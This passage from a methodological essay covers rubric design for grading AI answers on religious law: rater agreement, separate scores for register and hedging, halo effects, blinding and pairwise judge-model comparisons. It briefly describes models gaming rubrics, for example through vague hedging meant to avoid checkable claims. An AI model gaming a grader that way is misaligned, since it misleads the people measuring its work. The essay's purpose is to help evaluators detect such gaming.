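Jurists who agree on a ruling may still disagree about the quality of an argument for it, which would make the reasoning score mostly noise. This objection to the criterion is plausible, since the Thai bar examiners disagreed widely about the reasoning in a single essay.

*IslamicLegalBench* can't settle the question, because its figure of 0.73 combines lists, explanations and other tasks. That figure isn't obviously low, since it lies between the English and Arabic results for the annotators who checked rulings for Atif and colleagues. But the comparison is rough because the tasks and grades were different.

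Scorers should disagree less with this sheet because its questions are narrower. Two Shi'i or Sunni jurists could argue about whether an explanation is good, but they can look up whether desire is a condition in the Shafi'i manuals. Scorers will probably agree less on the application step, which needs more judgment.

A developer can measure this by having two jurists mark the same 100 answers and calculating their agreement for each step. The raw percentage should be reported as well, because the usual chance-corrected measure can look poor when almost every answer passes. Suppose each jurist passes 95 answers and they agree on 94 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the corrected figure is

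(0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

If each had passed 50 answers instead, the same 94 agreements would give 0.88. The test set should therefore include plenty of faulty arguments. If the jurists still often disagree about a step, they should discuss the disputed answers and rewrite that part of the key. If they still can't agree, the step may be useful as a written comment but shouldn't count towards the score.

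## Scoring register and hedging apart from the law

A jurist marking an answer's citations, ruling and reasoning may also find its tone dignified, curt or overconfident. That opinion can affect the legal marks if the form has no separate place for it.

The easiest remedy is to tell raters to ignore style, as *IslamicLegalBench* does when it asks evaluators to compare meaning and disregard paraphrase. This seems to work better when answers are easier to check. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 answers in maths, programming and essay writing, then made versions of each with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. They told two judge models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to grade only the content. The changes barely lowered programming scores, but informal wording still lowered essay scores by 1.9 points out of ten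 with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen.

These figures may overstate the problem, because style is arguably part of a good essay and both models are old. But the contrast suggests that style is less likely to distort scores for fidelity, which has an exact answer key, than scores for legal reasoning. Developers who want more protection than an instruction provides can either give register a small separate score or remove it from the answers before anyone marks the law.

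### A small score with a ceiling

A separate score for language lets raters credit an answer's wording without raising its score for the law. It also still gives the model some reward for writing in a way that suits the asker.

Rubrics for secular law already score style separately from legal accuracy. For *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote 12,337 yes-or-no items for 649 open-ended questions on Chinese law. Only 593 items, about 5%, concern clarity and structure, although items carry different numbers of points, so their share of the marks may differ. The rubric scores correct handling of uncertainty under legal accuracy, not style, and treats overconfident advice as a safety fault.

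Delivery counts for much more in a rubric for advice on digital privacy and security. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) has separate factual criteria for each of its 450 questions and applies the same delivery criteria to all of them, such as putting the most important information first. In its sample rubric, delivery is worth 13 of 43 points. The sample answer wrongly implies that a user's method of shredding files is secure. It earns 11 of the 30 factual points (37%) but all 13 delivery points, which raises its total to 56%.

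Better delivery can also raise a model's overall score. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 16 points higher than Qwen 3, but the share of required facts it included rose only from 83% to 88%. Its rate of delivery faults, such as giving more information than the question warrants, fell from 86% to 34%. With the sample rubric's weights, about three quarters of the gain would come from delivery.

That rubric scores the placement of the verdict separately from its correctness, which is worth copying. The sample answer opened with a verdict on the user's method, so it earned its points for putting the most important information first, even though the verdict was wrong.

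A register sheet for religious law could have four yes-or-no items:

- The ruling, right or wrong, comes in the first two sentences.
- A lay asker could follow the answer without looking up a term.
- The answer observes the ordinary courtesies of the asker's community.
- Its length and formality suit the question.

For the last item, raters could borrow from *PReMISE* (2026), which lists signs of rubric gaming, such as too much jargon for a casual question or a formal framework for a simple one.

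The maximum register score should be lower than the penalty for the smallest legal fault. On the fidelity scale, an answer that omits the required condition loses one point out of four. If each register item is worth 0.2 points on that scale, the maximum is 0.8, so good style can't make up for the missing condition. Answer A, the ornate one with the Hanafi ruling, would fail the first and last items and get 0.4. Answer B would get 0.8, and adding honorifics wouldn't raise either score.

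A low maximum score for delivery also limits how much noise it adds to the total. In the privacy study, the judge model's scores correlated with the researchers' at 0.96 on factual criteria but only 0.78 on delivery. Meiklejohn and colleagues attribute the difference to delivery being more subjective.

### Taking the register out first

The other design gives raters an answer with the style already removed. *SAHM*, the benchmark for Islamic finance, has a published procedure for doing this to fatwas. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the title, question and answer, with instructions to keep the original wording as far as possible and not to summarise. It then works through these steps:

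1. It flags the answer if it mainly sends the reader to another fatwa or link and gives no substantive ruling of its own.
2. In the question, it deletes greetings, honorifics, personal appeals and formal closings. It also deletes a scholar's name, unless the asker wants that scholar's opinion in particular.
3. In the answer, it deletes formal openings and closings, so that the text begins with the substance. "God knows best" goes too, unless it is part of practical advice.
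4. It deletes fatwa numbers, links and phrases that direct the reader elsewhere, and converts Arabic-Indic numerals to Western ones.
5. It keeps Qur'anic verses, hadith attributions, and citations of scholars and their opinions.

Two native Arabic speakers then reviewed 10% of the results in each category for clarity, faithful language and correctness. The cleaned fatwas supplied 9,953 training examples as well as the test questions. *SAHM* also describes the procedure as removing scholars' names, which conflicts with the instruction to keep cited scholars. A developer should follow the instruction, because removing a name such as al-Nawawi's from an answer removes a citation.

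*Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes nearly the same cleaning. Its developers removed answers that only referred readers elsewhere and kept 151,890 samples for training and for building a benchmark.

Both teams were preparing reference and training data from published fatwas. Some steps would have to change if the procedure were extended to answers that experts are about to rate. Citation raters need the original text, since a fatwa number or link may be the reference they have to check. An answer that only refers the asker elsewhere should stay in the set, because the rubric has to specify how to score it. It also makes sense to remove headings and bullet points, which most of the judge models in Soumik's tests strongly favoured.

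Some evidence suggests that changing the style of answers before judging them makes the judging fairer, but it comes from general tasks and concerns a different bias, the tendency of judge models to favour their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting the answers in another style cut this preference from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The remaining preference may be due to the answers' content.

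Deleting formulas would leave much of Answer A's style in place. It would remove "Know, O questioner", "God knows best" and the opening praise, but not "the words of the Exalted" or "a seemly allusion". Removing those phrases would mean rewriting the answer, which is riskier.

### When the edit changes the law

A rewrite can make a correct answer wrong. Jurists use "disliked" for an act that is better avoided but not forbidden, and an editor looking for plainer English could easily change it to "not allowed".

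A rewrite can also repair a wrong answer. Answer C told the husband to wash again because touching his wife arouses desire. The model rewriting it might substitute the Shafi'i reason, "because your skin touched hers", and the rater would then credit the answer for a reason it never contained. In training, the model that wrote the answer would be rewarded for the rewriting model's correction.

Automatic checks may miss such changes. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in more and less confident language. The rewrites had to preserve specified content and keep the original length and structure. In the less confident versions, hedges rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per thousand words, yet semantic similarity to the originals was still 0.998 out of 1.

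A separate measure of factual consistency was more sensitive. It scored the hedged versions at 0.895, the lowest of the four kinds of rewrite, and at 0.935 after the team removed hedges and emphatic words from the comparison. Hedging therefore explains part of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. In one of the team's examples, a method that works "while preserving" a paper's content becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it, which is a weaker claim.

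If the editor may only delete, a script can check that every remaining word appears in the original in the same order. It can't tell whether the deleted words contained a condition, so a jurist still has to look. For rewriting, a developer could run this test:

1. Collect answers that jurists have already marked, half of them right and half wrong. Include answers with a missing condition or a wrong reason.
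2. Edit them all with the same model and instructions that will prepare answers for the raters.
3. Have a jurist list the ruling, conditions, reasons and sources in each edited answer without seeing the original. A second jurist does the same for the originals.
4. Compare the lists, and count repairs and damage separately.

The separate counts matter because the two kinds of error can cancel out. Suppose the edit damages six of 100 right answers and repairs six of 100 wrong ones. The average legal score may hardly move, but the raters will have marked 12 answers for law that the model didn't give. Finding no changes would still leave some doubt, because if 3% of edits changed the law, a sample of 100 would show none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

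A developer can combine the designs by scoring register on the original answer and the law on a trimmed copy. Deleting formulas takes little effort and is fairly safe. Full rewriting is probably worth doing only if the matched-pair test shows that archaic diction changes the legal marks.

### Sorting the hedges

Hedging is harder to score separately, because some hedges state the law. A general scale for caution would not distinguish these from other hedges. For example, the judge instructions in *Jagged Judges* (2026) define hedging as opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. By that definition, Answer B is hedged because it says that cloth between the couple's hands would have kept the man's ablution valid.

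The rater deletes each hedge and checks whether the ruling changes. A hedge scores nothing unless deleting it changes the ruling, in which case it is a legal claim and the rater marks it against the answer key like any other.

| Kind of hedge | Example | Effect of deleting it | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | "If there was cloth between your hands, your ablution is still valid." | A man who wore gloves gets the wrong ruling | Mark it under fidelity, as a condition in the key |
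| Honest statement of uncertainty | "Ibn Hajar and al-Ramli disagree here, and I don't know whom scholars follow in your region." | Two possible rulings become one | Credit under fidelity if the key records the disagreement; a fault if the ruling is settled |
| Referral to a scholar | "Whether this was a divorce depends on your exact words and what you meant, so take them to a scholar." | The asker gets a ruling without the facts it depends on | Credit under fidelity if the key says those facts are needed and the answer names them |
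| Formulaic hedge | "And God knows best." | None | No gain and no loss |

A phrase such as "Ask a scholar you trust" is a formula when it follows a complete ruling. If it replaces the ruling, deleting it leaves no answer, so the rater should treat the response as "I don't know" and score it as the fidelity scale allows.

Raters should also try deleting all the hedges at once. *PReMISE* counts staying vague throughout an answer to avoid checkable claims as a sign of gaming. A script that searches for set phrases would miss "There may be grounds for caution here, and many would think it wise to wash." But without its hedges, that sentence doesn't state whether the man's ablution is broken, so it should score as an answer without a ruling.

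Medical rubrics show how to reward caution for its content. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer earns 7 points for discussing the trial evidence while acknowledging that the effects are uncertain, and 8 for explaining that the tea may support mood but isn't a sufficient treatment by itself. It loses 10 for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants. A general warning to be careful would meet neither positive criterion. Rubric items for religious law should be just as specific.

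Without such rules, the effect of a hedge may depend on who is marking. Jurists might reward pious caution, but all six judge models in the study of research papers scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the hedged version higher for 6%, with ties on the rest. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to confident papers in a follow-up with three of the models, all three gave lower scores. A developer who replaced jurists with a judge model could therefore start penalizing caution without meaning to.

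### Should the assistant give a ruling at all?

To score a referral fairly, a grader must know whether the assistant is supposed to issue rulings. Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts, has decided that its chatbot should not. Under the scoring rule in Sefaria's *Getting Evals Right for a Jewish AI Chatbot*, an answer to a user who asks for a rabbinic ruling passes if it supplies relevant sources and leaves the decision to the user, and fails if it issues the ruling itself. A judge model applies the rule.

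*SAHM*'s fatwa rubric works the other way, giving its largest share of points for the ruling and flagging any answer that avoids one.

An Ashkenazi Jew might ask whether he may eat rice at Passover. Two answers could quote Karo's ruling and Isserles's gloss and differ only in their last sentence. One suggests that he ask his rabbi, and the other says, "So you may not eat it." The first should pass Sefaria's test but would probably count as evasive under a rubric like *SAHM*'s. The second would fail Sefaria's test and do well under the rubric.

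Each policy suits its purpose. Every question in *SAHM* has a published ruling against which an answer can be checked. Sefaria runs a public service for Jews of every denomination. It says that AI should support learning and not replace rabbis, and that its tools aren't meant to settle on a single "right" answer where the texts disagree. It also won't let users assign the assistant a denominational voice, such as that of an Orthodox or Reform rabbi. The assistant therefore can't meet the fidelity criterion, which requires it to give the ruling of the asker's own community as the answer.

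A developer who adopts Sefaria's policy therefore has to change the fidelity criterion as well as the marks for caution. Answers A and B would both fail, since each tells the husband what to do. Fidelity would instead depend on whether the answer includes the sources that his school relies on and labels them correctly. A developer could also choose a policy between the two, in which the assistant states the school's established ruling but refers the asker to a scholar when the case depends on personal facts.

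If the rubric doesn't specify how to score a referral, one rater may give it full marks for humility while another gives it zero for evasion. Their average would be half marks, which neither thinks it deserves. The assistant's instructions also need to state the policy, since abstention in FiqhQA varied so much with how the prompt was worded. Sefaria's *Learn about the technology and guardrails of our library chatbot*, for example, lists a guardrail that keeps the assistant from giving a *psak halakhah*, a ruling on Jewish law.

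Neither policy rewards an answer that only says "ask your rabbi". *SAHM* would flag it. Sefaria requires relevant sources and has experts check whether the assistant answered the question.

### Manner as part of a good answer

Some people would object to separating register from substance. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* says that Islamic content requires reverent style as well as theological accuracy and precise attribution, and warns that an inappropriate tone can cause spiritual harm. On this view, a mufti who closes with "God knows best" is admitting that his ruling is a human opinion and may be wrong. The phrase doesn't change the ruling, but without it a reader may take the ruling for more than an opinion.

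This is a good reason to score register rather than remove it altogether. But it doesn't justify letting manner affect the legal marks, because the answer with the best tone may not be the most accurate. In the same study, a judge model compared essays by three systems on 50 topics. It chose GPT-4o's essay as the best in tone 48 times, but Ansari AI's as the most accurate on Islamic matters 42 times. When it scored the essays one at a time, it gave GPT-4o slightly higher marks for accuracy, so the accuracy ranking is uncertain.

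It also does not justify a large share of the marks. Four of the study's six scored criteria are structure, thematic focus, clarity and originality, and only two concern Islamic accuracy and sources. Fanar averaged 2.29 out of 5 on those two but 3.04 overall.

Scholars from the asker's community can decide what the courtesy item on the register sheet requires, including whether a machine should end its answers with a mufti's closing formula. If they want the formula, it can count towards that item once, and repeating it adds nothing to the score.

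## Keeping the separate scores independent

An expert can give an answer four separate scores that all reflect one general impression, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, a jurist who admires the scholarship in Answer A, the learned answer that gives a Shafi'i the Hanafi ruling, may score it higher on all four criteria.

As a simplification, the mark for criterion *k* can be written as

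*m*ₖ = *q*ₖ + *hG*,

where *q*ₖ is the answer's quality on that criterion, *G* is the rater's general impression and *h* is how far the impression spreads. Adding up four such marks gives the four qualities plus 4*hG*. If classical phrasing raises *G*, it now earns credit in four places instead of one, so splitting the form achieves little unless *h* is small.

### From army officers to essay markers

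Thorndike (1920) gave the effect its name. The US Army firmly instructed officers to rate physique, intelligence, leadership and character independently. Yet when one officer rated 137 aviation cadets, his marks for intelligence correlated with those for physique at 0.51, leadership at 0.58 and character at 0.64. (At 0, two sets of marks are unrelated, and at 1 they rise and fall exactly together.) The correlations alone can't show how much of the link between marks was error, because some of these qualities may actually be related.

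Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) ran a cleaner test for *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, in which groups of 40 raters marked the same 2,000 school essays. Four groups each marked one quality (development, organisation, voice, or conventions such as spelling), and another group marked all four. Correlations between qualities ran from 0.42 to 0.63 when each quality had its own raters, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same raters marked all four. The all-four group's marks for organisation correlated at 0.75 with its own marks for voice, but at only 0.65 with the marks from the group that marked only organisation.

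Lai and colleagues didn't assign raters to groups at random, though raters agreed with each other about equally well within each group. They also found signs that even when each rater scored only one quality, the marks were related in ways the qualities themselves didn't explain. Those raters saw the whole essay, so a strong argument could still have influenced a mark for spelling.

Giving each criterion to a different rater may not be enough if the scoring form itself pushes the marks together. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied a writing test taken by about 87,000 pupils in Western Australia. Raters marked nine criteria, most of them from 0 to 7. About 55% of pupils got nearly the same mark on every criterion, with at most two exceptions, and total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for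 all ones, all twos and all threes. In a follow-up, 27 raters marked 632 scripts, each marking only one criterion, and the apparent halo effect remained.

Rewriting overlapping descriptions helped only modestly. The bunching disappeared after the test's designers gave each criterion as many levels as markers could tell apart, from three for paragraphing to seven for vocabulary. This is weaker evidence of independent scoring than it looks, because scales of unequal length would spread out the totals even if markers were still working from one impression. But unequal scales have no downside, and the four criteria for religious law already use them, so a developer shouldn't turn them all into marks out of five just to make the form tidier.

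### Do judge models confuse criteria?

Early judge models mixed up the criteria they were asked to score. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* by damaging texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that the marks for correctness and style both depended heavily on the same underlying factor, with a loading of 0.81 each. That could be a halo effect, or the more accurate answers may have been better written.

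A newer experiment rules out that second explanation by keeping the answer fixed and changing the list of criteria. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B marked medical answers on up to ten criteria, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with all of them in one request. About 11% of verdicts changed, and only 36% of answers kept the same verdict on every criterion. Repeating the same request changed at most 2% of verdicts, so random variation can't explain the difference. The experiment shows that a verdict depends on which other criteria are on the list, but it doesn't show which verdict is right.

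Telling a judge model to score each criterion independently doesn't reliably make it do so. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judge models that handle images as well as text, instructed them to analyse each criterion "independently and exclusively". GPT-4o still did clearly worse when given all the criteria in one request than in separate requests, while results for other models varied.

Separate requests seem to reduce halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had judge models mark Brazilian exam essays on five competencies, then measured the correlation that remained between competency scores after allowing for each essay's overall quality and each judge's strictness. Scoring each competency in its own request cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models, although one of the six didn't improve. When judge models and two trained human raters scored the same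 English essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two humans, but Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved because the result changed with the method of calculation.

Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three judge models score 5,003 combinations of an answer and a criterion, once with all criteria in one request and once with a separate request for each. Their main conclusions, about whether cheaper classifiers can replace such judges, held either way. They also note that using separate requests raises the cost far less than it raises the number of requests.

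All of this evidence comes from essays, medicine and general tasks. Jurists marking fatwas against a key may show a stronger or weaker halo effect, so a developer needs to test for it as well as guard against it.

### Dividing the work, and what it costs

The procedure has four steps.

1. **Calibrate.** Raters practise on examples that jurists have already scored and agreed on. Some should score high on one criterion and low on another, like Answer A, so that raters get used to giving uneven marks. Lai and colleagues let raters start only after they had matched the experts' marks on at least 80% of the essays in two of three practice sets.
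2. **Give different criteria to different raters,** and show each rater only what the criterion needs, with the name of the model removed.
3. **Mark one criterion at a time** across all the answers, in a new random order for each criterion.
4. **Finish the legal scores before anyone scores register,** and don't let raters change them afterwards.

For the husband's question about touching his wife's hand, the raters could see the following:

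| Criterion | Rater | What the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A librarian, then a jurist | Each source beside the claim it serves, and the asker's school |
| Fidelity | A jurist of the school | The question, the key, and the answer with its references covered |
| Reasoning | Another jurist of the school | The question, the key, and the ruling with its reasons and evidence |
| Register | A reader from the asker's community | The question and the original answer, but no key or legal scores |

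The reasoning rater has to see the evidence, because one of Answer A's faults is that it relies on the report of the kiss. The fidelity rater doesn't need the evidence, so a script can replace each reference with a label such as "source 1".

A small team may have only one jurist from the school, but she can still mark all the answers for fidelity on one day and for reasoning on another. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, mention an old finding that marks for two traits correlated more strongly when the traits were closer together on the form, which suggests that separating the marking of two criteria helps keep their scores independent.

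The cost depends mostly on rereading. Suppose a developer has 200 answers. Reading one takes two minutes, and scoring it takes ten minutes for citations, two for fidelity, six for reasoning and one for register. These times are invented. A jurist who reads each answer once and gives all four scores needs 21 minutes per answer, or 70 hours. The safeguards add the following:

| Choice | Extra hours | Reason |
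|---|---|---|
| Different raters for different criteria | 20 | Three more readings of each answer |
| One criterion at a time | 20 with a single rater, 0 if the raters already differ | The same three readings |
| Showing only what the criterion needs | 10 | An assistant spends three minutes preparing each answer |
| Legal scores before register | 0 | Only the order changes |
| Calibration | 12 | Three hours for each criterion |

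With different raters and all the other safeguards, the total is 112 hours, or 60% more than before. If a librarian can do six of the ten minutes on citations and a lay reader scores register, 30 of those hours don't need a jurist. A developer who can't afford all the safeguards should at least fix the order of scoring and have the jurist mark fidelity in a separate pass.

### Comparing correlations with a carefully scored set

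The scores should correlate somewhat. A jurist who knows the Shafi'i manuals well will tend to cite and reason better than one who doesn't, and the same is true of models. Eckes and Jin (2022) describe the usual distinction between "true" halo, which comes from real links between the qualities being scored, and "illusory" halo, which comes from the rater. A developer who aimed for zero correlation would be asking raters to ignore real differences between answers.

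The rubric itself creates some correlation between the scores. Answer A's one mistake, following the wrong school, lowers its scores for citations, fidelity and reasoning. Raters who mark it that way are following the rubric correctly.

A carefully scored set shows how much correlation to expect:

1. Take 100 answers that the ordinary raters have already marked.
2. Have two other jurists score each answer against the key, one criterion at a time, with the sources open and no time limit. They settle any disagreements by going back to the manuals.
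3. Calculate the correlation between two criteria, such as fidelity and reasoning, in both sets of scores.
4. Treat a higher correlation in the ordinary ratings as a sign of halo.

Both sets must cover the same answers, because answers from a mixture of strong and weak models produce higher correlations than answers from one model. At the invented times above, step 2 takes about 40 hours for these two criteria, not counting the discussions.

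Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fidelity and reasoning correlate at 0.75 in the ordinary ratings and at 0.45 in the careful set. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.65 to 0.83 and 0.28 to 0.59. The intervals don't overlap, so the raters are very probably linking the two criteria more closely than the answers justify.

Equal correlations wouldn't prove that the raters are free of halo, because random errors in marking pull correlations down. If two raters' marks for the same criterion correlate at only 0.6, for fidelity and for reasoning alike, and their errors are independent, a true correlation of 0.45 should appear as

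0.45 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.27.

Ordinary ratings that correlated at 0.45 would then contain a good deal of halo, even though the careful set had the same correlation. Such noise is common. In the essay study by Lai and colleagues, the correlation between two raters' marks for the same quality was between 0.39 and 0.55.

A developer also shouldn't take a high reliability coefficient for the whole rubric as a good sign, because the coefficient rises when the criteria agree with each other, and halo makes them agree. In Western Australia the old form had a reliability of about 0.96 and the redesigned one about 0.94, but Humphry and Heldsinger warn that the higher figure doesn't make the old form better.

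### Planting answers with uneven quality

Correlations can suggest halo, but Saal and colleagues point out that only an experiment can demonstrate its strong form. In that form, a rater's general impression changes a specific mark even though the rater has enough information to judge that quality separately.

Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, ran such an experiment with 51 trainee teachers. They made two versions of each of four essays, one with one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and the other with seven. The extra errors lowered the marks on five of six scales that had nothing to do with spelling, including the support of arguments. In a second study with 66 trainees, the errors affected all six scales. Half the trainees had first read one sentence warning that spelling strongly influences teachers, and the warning reduced the effect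 on three of the scales. A warning is worth giving because it takes seconds, but it isn't enough to keep the scores independent.

Answer A is a good test for jurists because its scholarship is sound but its ruling is wrong. A developer can mix 30 answers like it in with the ordinary ones to test for a halo effect in both directions, checking whether sound scholarship raises the score for the ruling and whether a wrong ruling lowers the score for scholarship.

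To test whether learned sources raise the fidelity score, evaluators can pair each planted answer with a plain version that has the same wrong ruling but no sources. Both versions deserve 0 out of 4 for fidelity. If raters give the learned versions an average of 0.9 and the plain ones 0.2, the 0.2 is ordinary error and the difference of 0.7 comes from the sources. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from about 0.2 to 1.2.

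One way to test whether a wrong ruling lowers the citation score is to keep the answer the same and change the asker from a Shafi'i to a Hanafi, for whom the ruling is right. Leaving out the authority check, the share of citations that pass should stay the same. If raters passed 95% for the Hanafi and 80% for the Shafi'i, they would be marking down good citations because the ruling was wrong. The answer isn't edited in this version of the test, so nobody has to check that a rewrite preserved the law.

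All the figures in these two tests are invented. Averages can also hide the most serious errors. An average of 0.9 could mean that six of the 30 learned answers got full marks for a wrong ruling, three got one point and the rest got nothing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections for each line of a checklist. This requires answers whose correct scores are already known, such as the planted ones. In this example, the false acceptance rate would be 20%, and the developer could hide the references from the fidelity raters and repeat the test to see whether the rate falls.

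### Faults that only the whole answer shows

Splitting up the scoring can also hide faults. Suppose an answer tells the husband that his ablution is broken, gives the Shafi'i reason and cites a genuine source, then adds that God is merciful and he shouldn't trouble himself over such things. It could score well on every criterion, and he might still pray without washing. Or if he mentions a surgical dressing on his arm, an answer could be right about touch but give harmful advice about washing, which a key written for the question of touch wouldn't cover.

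*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, raises this objection to rubrics in general. A list of criteria lets judges ignore anything not on it, and each added criterion can interfere with the others. The survey also reports that rubrics make judging more accurate on ordinary examples but less accurate on adversarial ones.

An overall check addresses much of the objection. After the separate scores are final, a jurist who did not assign any of them reads the question and the whole answer and decides whether the answer would mislead or harm the asker in a way that the criteria missed. If so, she quotes the sentence that causes the problem and explains why, and a second jurist reviews her finding. She can't raise a score or give a mark out of ten, because that would bring back a holistic score, which rewards style. At three minutes per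 answer, the check adds ten hours for 200 answers.

Some evidence supports putting the overall judgment first instead. Lai and colleagues cite a think-aloud study of raters that suggests this order when a form asks for both overall and criterion scores, and Jansen and colleagues used it to limit interference between the scales. The order makes sense when one rater gives every score, because detailed marking might distort her overall view. When a different person does the overall check after the criterion scores are final, she hasn't done the detailed marking, and her opinion can't affect those scores.

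If the check keeps finding the same fault, the developer should add it to the key or the rubric. Otherwise the reviewing jurist has to catch it again in every batch.

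## Blinded comparisons and written justifications

A jurist who marks only one criterion can still let her opinion of a model affect the mark. If she has caught the model inventing hadith, she may read its next answer with suspicion. The simplest protection is to hide the model's name, but developers can also hide other information. They can also require her to write down what in the answer justified the mark.

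### What raters shouldn't see

| What to hide | How | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | A new random code for every answer | A recognisable style |
| Other raters' scores | Separate forms, locked on entry | Talk between colleagues |
| The order of the answers | Random order, reversed for half the raters | An effect on single verdicts, though not on the average |
| The style | Removing set formulas and layout | Diction and length |

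The code has to change with every answer, because raters who see "Model 2" on 50 answers will form an opinion of Model 2.

Hiding the source of an answer fails if the style reveals it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed people justifications for moral and non-moral choices and asked whether a human or a language model had written each one. People guessed right more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. Length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced their guesses. They were also less likely to agree with a justification they believed was a model's, whoever had written it. Jurists who read answers from the same two or three models for weeks would probably guess better.

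A developer can check how well the blinding worked by asking raters, after their last score, to guess which model wrote each answer. If there are two models and the raters guess 70 of 100 correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 78%. This is above the 50% expected by chance, so the raters can evidently tell the models apart to some extent. The developer can then check whether raters marked a model's answers differently when they recognised it. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, since a rater may have guessed the weaker model because the answer handled the law badly.

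### Choosing between two answers

Many raters find it easier to say which of two explanations is better than to decide whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. A comparison on a single criterion, such as legal reasoning, could go like this:

1. Take two answers to the same question, for an asker of the same school, and remove whatever the criterion doesn't need.
2. Have the jurist mark each answer alone against the key, and lock those marks.
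3. Show her the two answers side by side. Another jurist sees them in the opposite order. A judge model compares each pair twice, once in each order.
4. Let the rater choose "left is better", "right is better", "equally good" or "equally bad".
5. If the two orders produce opposite verdicts, record a tie or ask a third jurist.

Step 2 adapts a remedy from *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), which found that judge models favored long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two answers directly. Having the model reason about each answer separately before comparing them reduced this preference. The rule in step 5 comes from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which recommends it for judge models.

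The order in which two answers are shown can strongly affect which one wins. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how many test items a benchmark needs, found that the answer shown first had an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, 1.23 times the median difference that such comparisons try to detect. Suppose one model's answers win 60% of comparisons when they appear on the left and 44% when they appear on the right. The average is 52%, close to even, but a developer who always put that model on the left would report a clear lead.

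The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of answers. Eight answers to one question need eight marks, but they form 28 pairs, which takes 56 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders. A developer can compare only some of the pairs and use the formula that turns preferences into rewards to give each answer a number. This method assumes that the preferences are consistent, which isn't always true. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that two Llama 3 models preferred one answer to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third, in about 8% and 11% of cases.

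### What a tie can mean

Suppose two answers both tell a Shafi'i that touching his wife's hand leaves his ablution intact. Both misstate his school's rule, so a rater who has to pick the better one on fidelity will probably choose on style. The form should therefore offer "equally bad" as well as "equally good".

Ties can also hide real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave three judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source titles, citation markers or similar features. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose that version 85.8% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time. Extra length didn't explain GPT-5.5's preference. The full display and the source labels alone triggered it most strongly, and stricter instructions to ignore citations suppressed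 it.

The stricter instructions stopped the judges from rewarding the display of citations, but also led them to overlook missing steps in an answer's support. Zhao and colleagues made 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but one had citations and omitted or weakened a necessary step in its support. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time.

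The same could happen with Answer B and Answer C, which give the same ruling for different reasons. A rater told to look only at the law might call them equal. Developers should therefore add some pairs like this one to the ordinary pairs, along with some that differ only in style. Of these added pairs, raters should call only the ones that differ in style ties.

Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the false ties with a two-step method. A model first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, supporting steps and omissions, and a judge then compared the records. The three judges picked the complete answer at least 97% of the time. The method cost more than five times as much as a single comparison. Because the first step already identifies omissions, it may do part of the judging. The rewrite, like any other, could also change the law stated in an answer.

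### Comparisons separate answers better but expose raters to style

The best argument for comparing answers directly is that separate scores are often tied. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge model gave both answers in a pair the same score 59.8% of the time. When it compared the same pairs directly, ties fell to 3.9%, and its effective rate of correct choices rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. If a tie counts as a coin flip, then excluding ties, the separate scores were right about 76% of the time and the direct comparisons about 82%, so most of the gain came from breaking ties.

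Comparisons can also be reliable with few raters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates that a single judge model, with the order balanced, ranks systems with a reliability of 0.93 after 24 items. But reliability measures consistency, so a judge that always prefers classical phrasing could also score high on it.

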